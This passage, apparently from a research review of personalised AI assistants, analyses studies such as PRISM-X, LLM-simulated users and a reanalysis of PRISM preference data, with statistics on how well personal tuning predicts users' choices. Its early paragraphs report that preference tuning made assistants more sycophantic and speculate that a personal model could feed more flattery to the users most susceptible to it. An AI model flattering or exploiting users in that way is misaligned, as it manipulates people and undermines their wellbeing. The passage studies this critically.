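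The researchers also had a language model score the assistants' side of each conversation for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Tuning raised the score for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, for acting like a friend by 0.63, and for giving specific, concrete content by 0.46. With length held constant, each additional point for specificity was associated with a 4.9-point increase in participants' ratings, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for acting like a friend.

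Multiplying each increase by its reward gives 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for friendliness. On average, people rated the two tuned assistants 6.9 points above the two untuned ones. Sycophancy and friendliness together may therefore account for about a quarter of that difference. These are only associations, and some of the effect may run the other way. When users became more flattering, the assistant's next reply tended to do the same, so an enjoyable conversation may have raised the score for sycophancy.

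Ratings given after a few minutes can't show whether users benefit over months. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that flattering assistants make people behave less considerately towards others, and that friendly ones can encourage emotional attachment. Both tuned assistants were flattering and friendly, so pooling users' preferences does not avoid the problem. But a personal model could learn which users respond most to flattery and give them more of it.

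### Simulated users

Most published tests of personalised assistants use language models to play the users. To check this practice, Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. The model received the participant's demographic details and their descriptions of their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. In one version, it held its own conversations with the four assistants. In an easier version, it ranked the assistants after reading the participant's real conversations.

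| Basis for predicting a participant's favourite | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Simulated user, from its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Naming the personal assistant every time | about 33% |
| Simulated user, from the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

We estimated the third row from how often people ranked each assistant first. By this estimate, the simulated users that held their own conversations predicted a participant's favourite no better than a rule that ignores the participant. Those that read the real conversations did better, though this could be because they recognised which conversations had gone well by anyone's standards.

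Simulated users recovered the broad order of the four assistants. Preference strengths estimated from their rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or more, but a high correlation across four assistants is easy to get when two are much more popular than the others. The version given the real conversations ranked the pooled assistant above the personal one, reversing the human result on the comparison that matters most here.

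When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first assistant in the list highest 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, whereas people's choices depended only slightly on position. They also flattered the assistants far more than real users did, and tended to avoid subjects that real users raised, such as abortion and immigration.

These failings weaken one of the few tests of personalised humour. In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models play 50 invented users over ten sessions each. The profiles covered 35 aspects of personality, including four styles of humour, and the simulated users scored each reply on seven qualities, including whether any humour suited the user's taste and the situation. Overall, one assistant scored 28% higher than another that had remembered far more facts about the users, which suggests that an assistant can remember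 more about users without pleasing them more. But no real person with any of these profiles judged a joke. GPT-4o was an older model with a simple prompt, and better simulators may predict individuals' preferences more accurately, but their developers would have to show this by comparing the predictions with real people's choices.

### What PRISM can predict about one person

In their October 2026 reanalysis of PRISM, Chen and colleagues also compared other kinds of personal information with the written comments described earlier. Their pooled model used features of the text, the identity of the language model and its position on the screen. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly before they added any personal information.

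| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's past liking for particular language models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's own weights on text features | −0.02 |
| Add the priorities the person stated in a survey | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a stronger pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

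Even the gain from written comments may be due to chance. Of the twelve additions, only comments had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. If none of the additions helped and the tests were independent, at least one interval would lie above zero about a quarter of the time.

People differed in lasting ways, so we can estimate how much perfect knowledge of these differences would have added. The features in the pooled model explained about 26% of the variance in ratings of answers to the same prompt. By the formula we use throughout, a model that explains 26% of the variance should get about 67% of pairs right, which is close to the actual figure.

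The five largest lasting differences were in people's weights on length, refusals, coherence, the density of facts and names, and the use of lists. Each feature has a variance of 1, so if the features are unrelated, the variance that these personal weights add is the sum of their own variances:

$$0.17^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.08^2 \approx 0.07$$

Perfect personal weights would therefore raise explained variance from about 26% to about 32% and accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. So the gains were tiny partly because people differed only modestly in how they valued these features.

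A shortage of data accounts for the rest. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, estimates of a person's weight on length from two halves of their conversations correlated at only 0.044. By the formula for the reliability of an average, an estimate from all six of the median participant's conversations would have a reliability of about 0.08. At that level, personal weights should add only about 0.2 points, which is too little to detect. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take about 65 conversations per person, each with several rated answers.

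More data alone may not be enough, since Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even among their 37 most active users. A gain of about a point would be hard to detect in such a small group, but a large gain should have been visible.

### Why personal tuning gained so little

The same two causes probably apply to PRISM-X, because its personal assistant learned from the same short histories. P-DPO can pick up tastes that Chen and colleagues' features miss, so the calculation above doesn't set a limit on it. But with so few conversations per person, we expect shrinkage to keep each personal assistant close to the pooled one.

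A change in tastes over the two years is a less likely explanation. When participants saw the description of their ideal assistant they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with their own words, and 47% edited the text, but the edits were mostly small.

The 50-word limit in PRISM matters more, because people differed most on length and the limit hid most of that difference. Someone who wants a full page and someone who wants three sentences may both choose the longer of two answers within the limit. Short answers also leave little room to vary structure, level of detail or tone. The assistants in PRISM-X had learned from this data, and their opening answers were only about 60 words long. Personal tuning might therefore help more with essays or long explanations.

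The small base model also limits the result, since leading assistants are now far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. An assistant can adapt to a user only if it can write noticeably different answers that are all good. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models write 50 metaphors about time each, the 1,250 results fell into two main groups, and most compared time to a river. Kirk and colleagues expect personalised prompting in particular to work better with stronger models, although their own 70-billion-parameter version did about as badly as the small one.

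The experiment also didn't test humour. Participants could ask for a joke, but none of the four kinds of conversation called for one. We estimated earlier that a perfect personal model would beat a perfect pooled one by about 12 percentage points on choices between jokes. That is about five times the 2.4 points above, but it includes every kind of lasting taste, while the smaller figure covers only five features of a text. LiteraryTaste reported a gap of eight points for fiction, but its personal and collective models predicted different things.

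To see what 12 points would mean for a user, suppose an assistant writes two jokes for each request and tells the one that its preference model scores higher. With shared appeal at 10% of the variance and private taste at 31%, the scores of a perfect pooled model and a perfect personal model correlate at

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.31}} \approx 0.49$$

The two models would then choose the same joke for about 66 of every 100 requests. For the other 34, the user would prefer the personal model's choice 23 times and the pooled model's 11 times, because noise affects even a perfect prediction. A real personal model would have a smaller advantage, because it would have to learn the user's sense of humour from a limited number of reactions.
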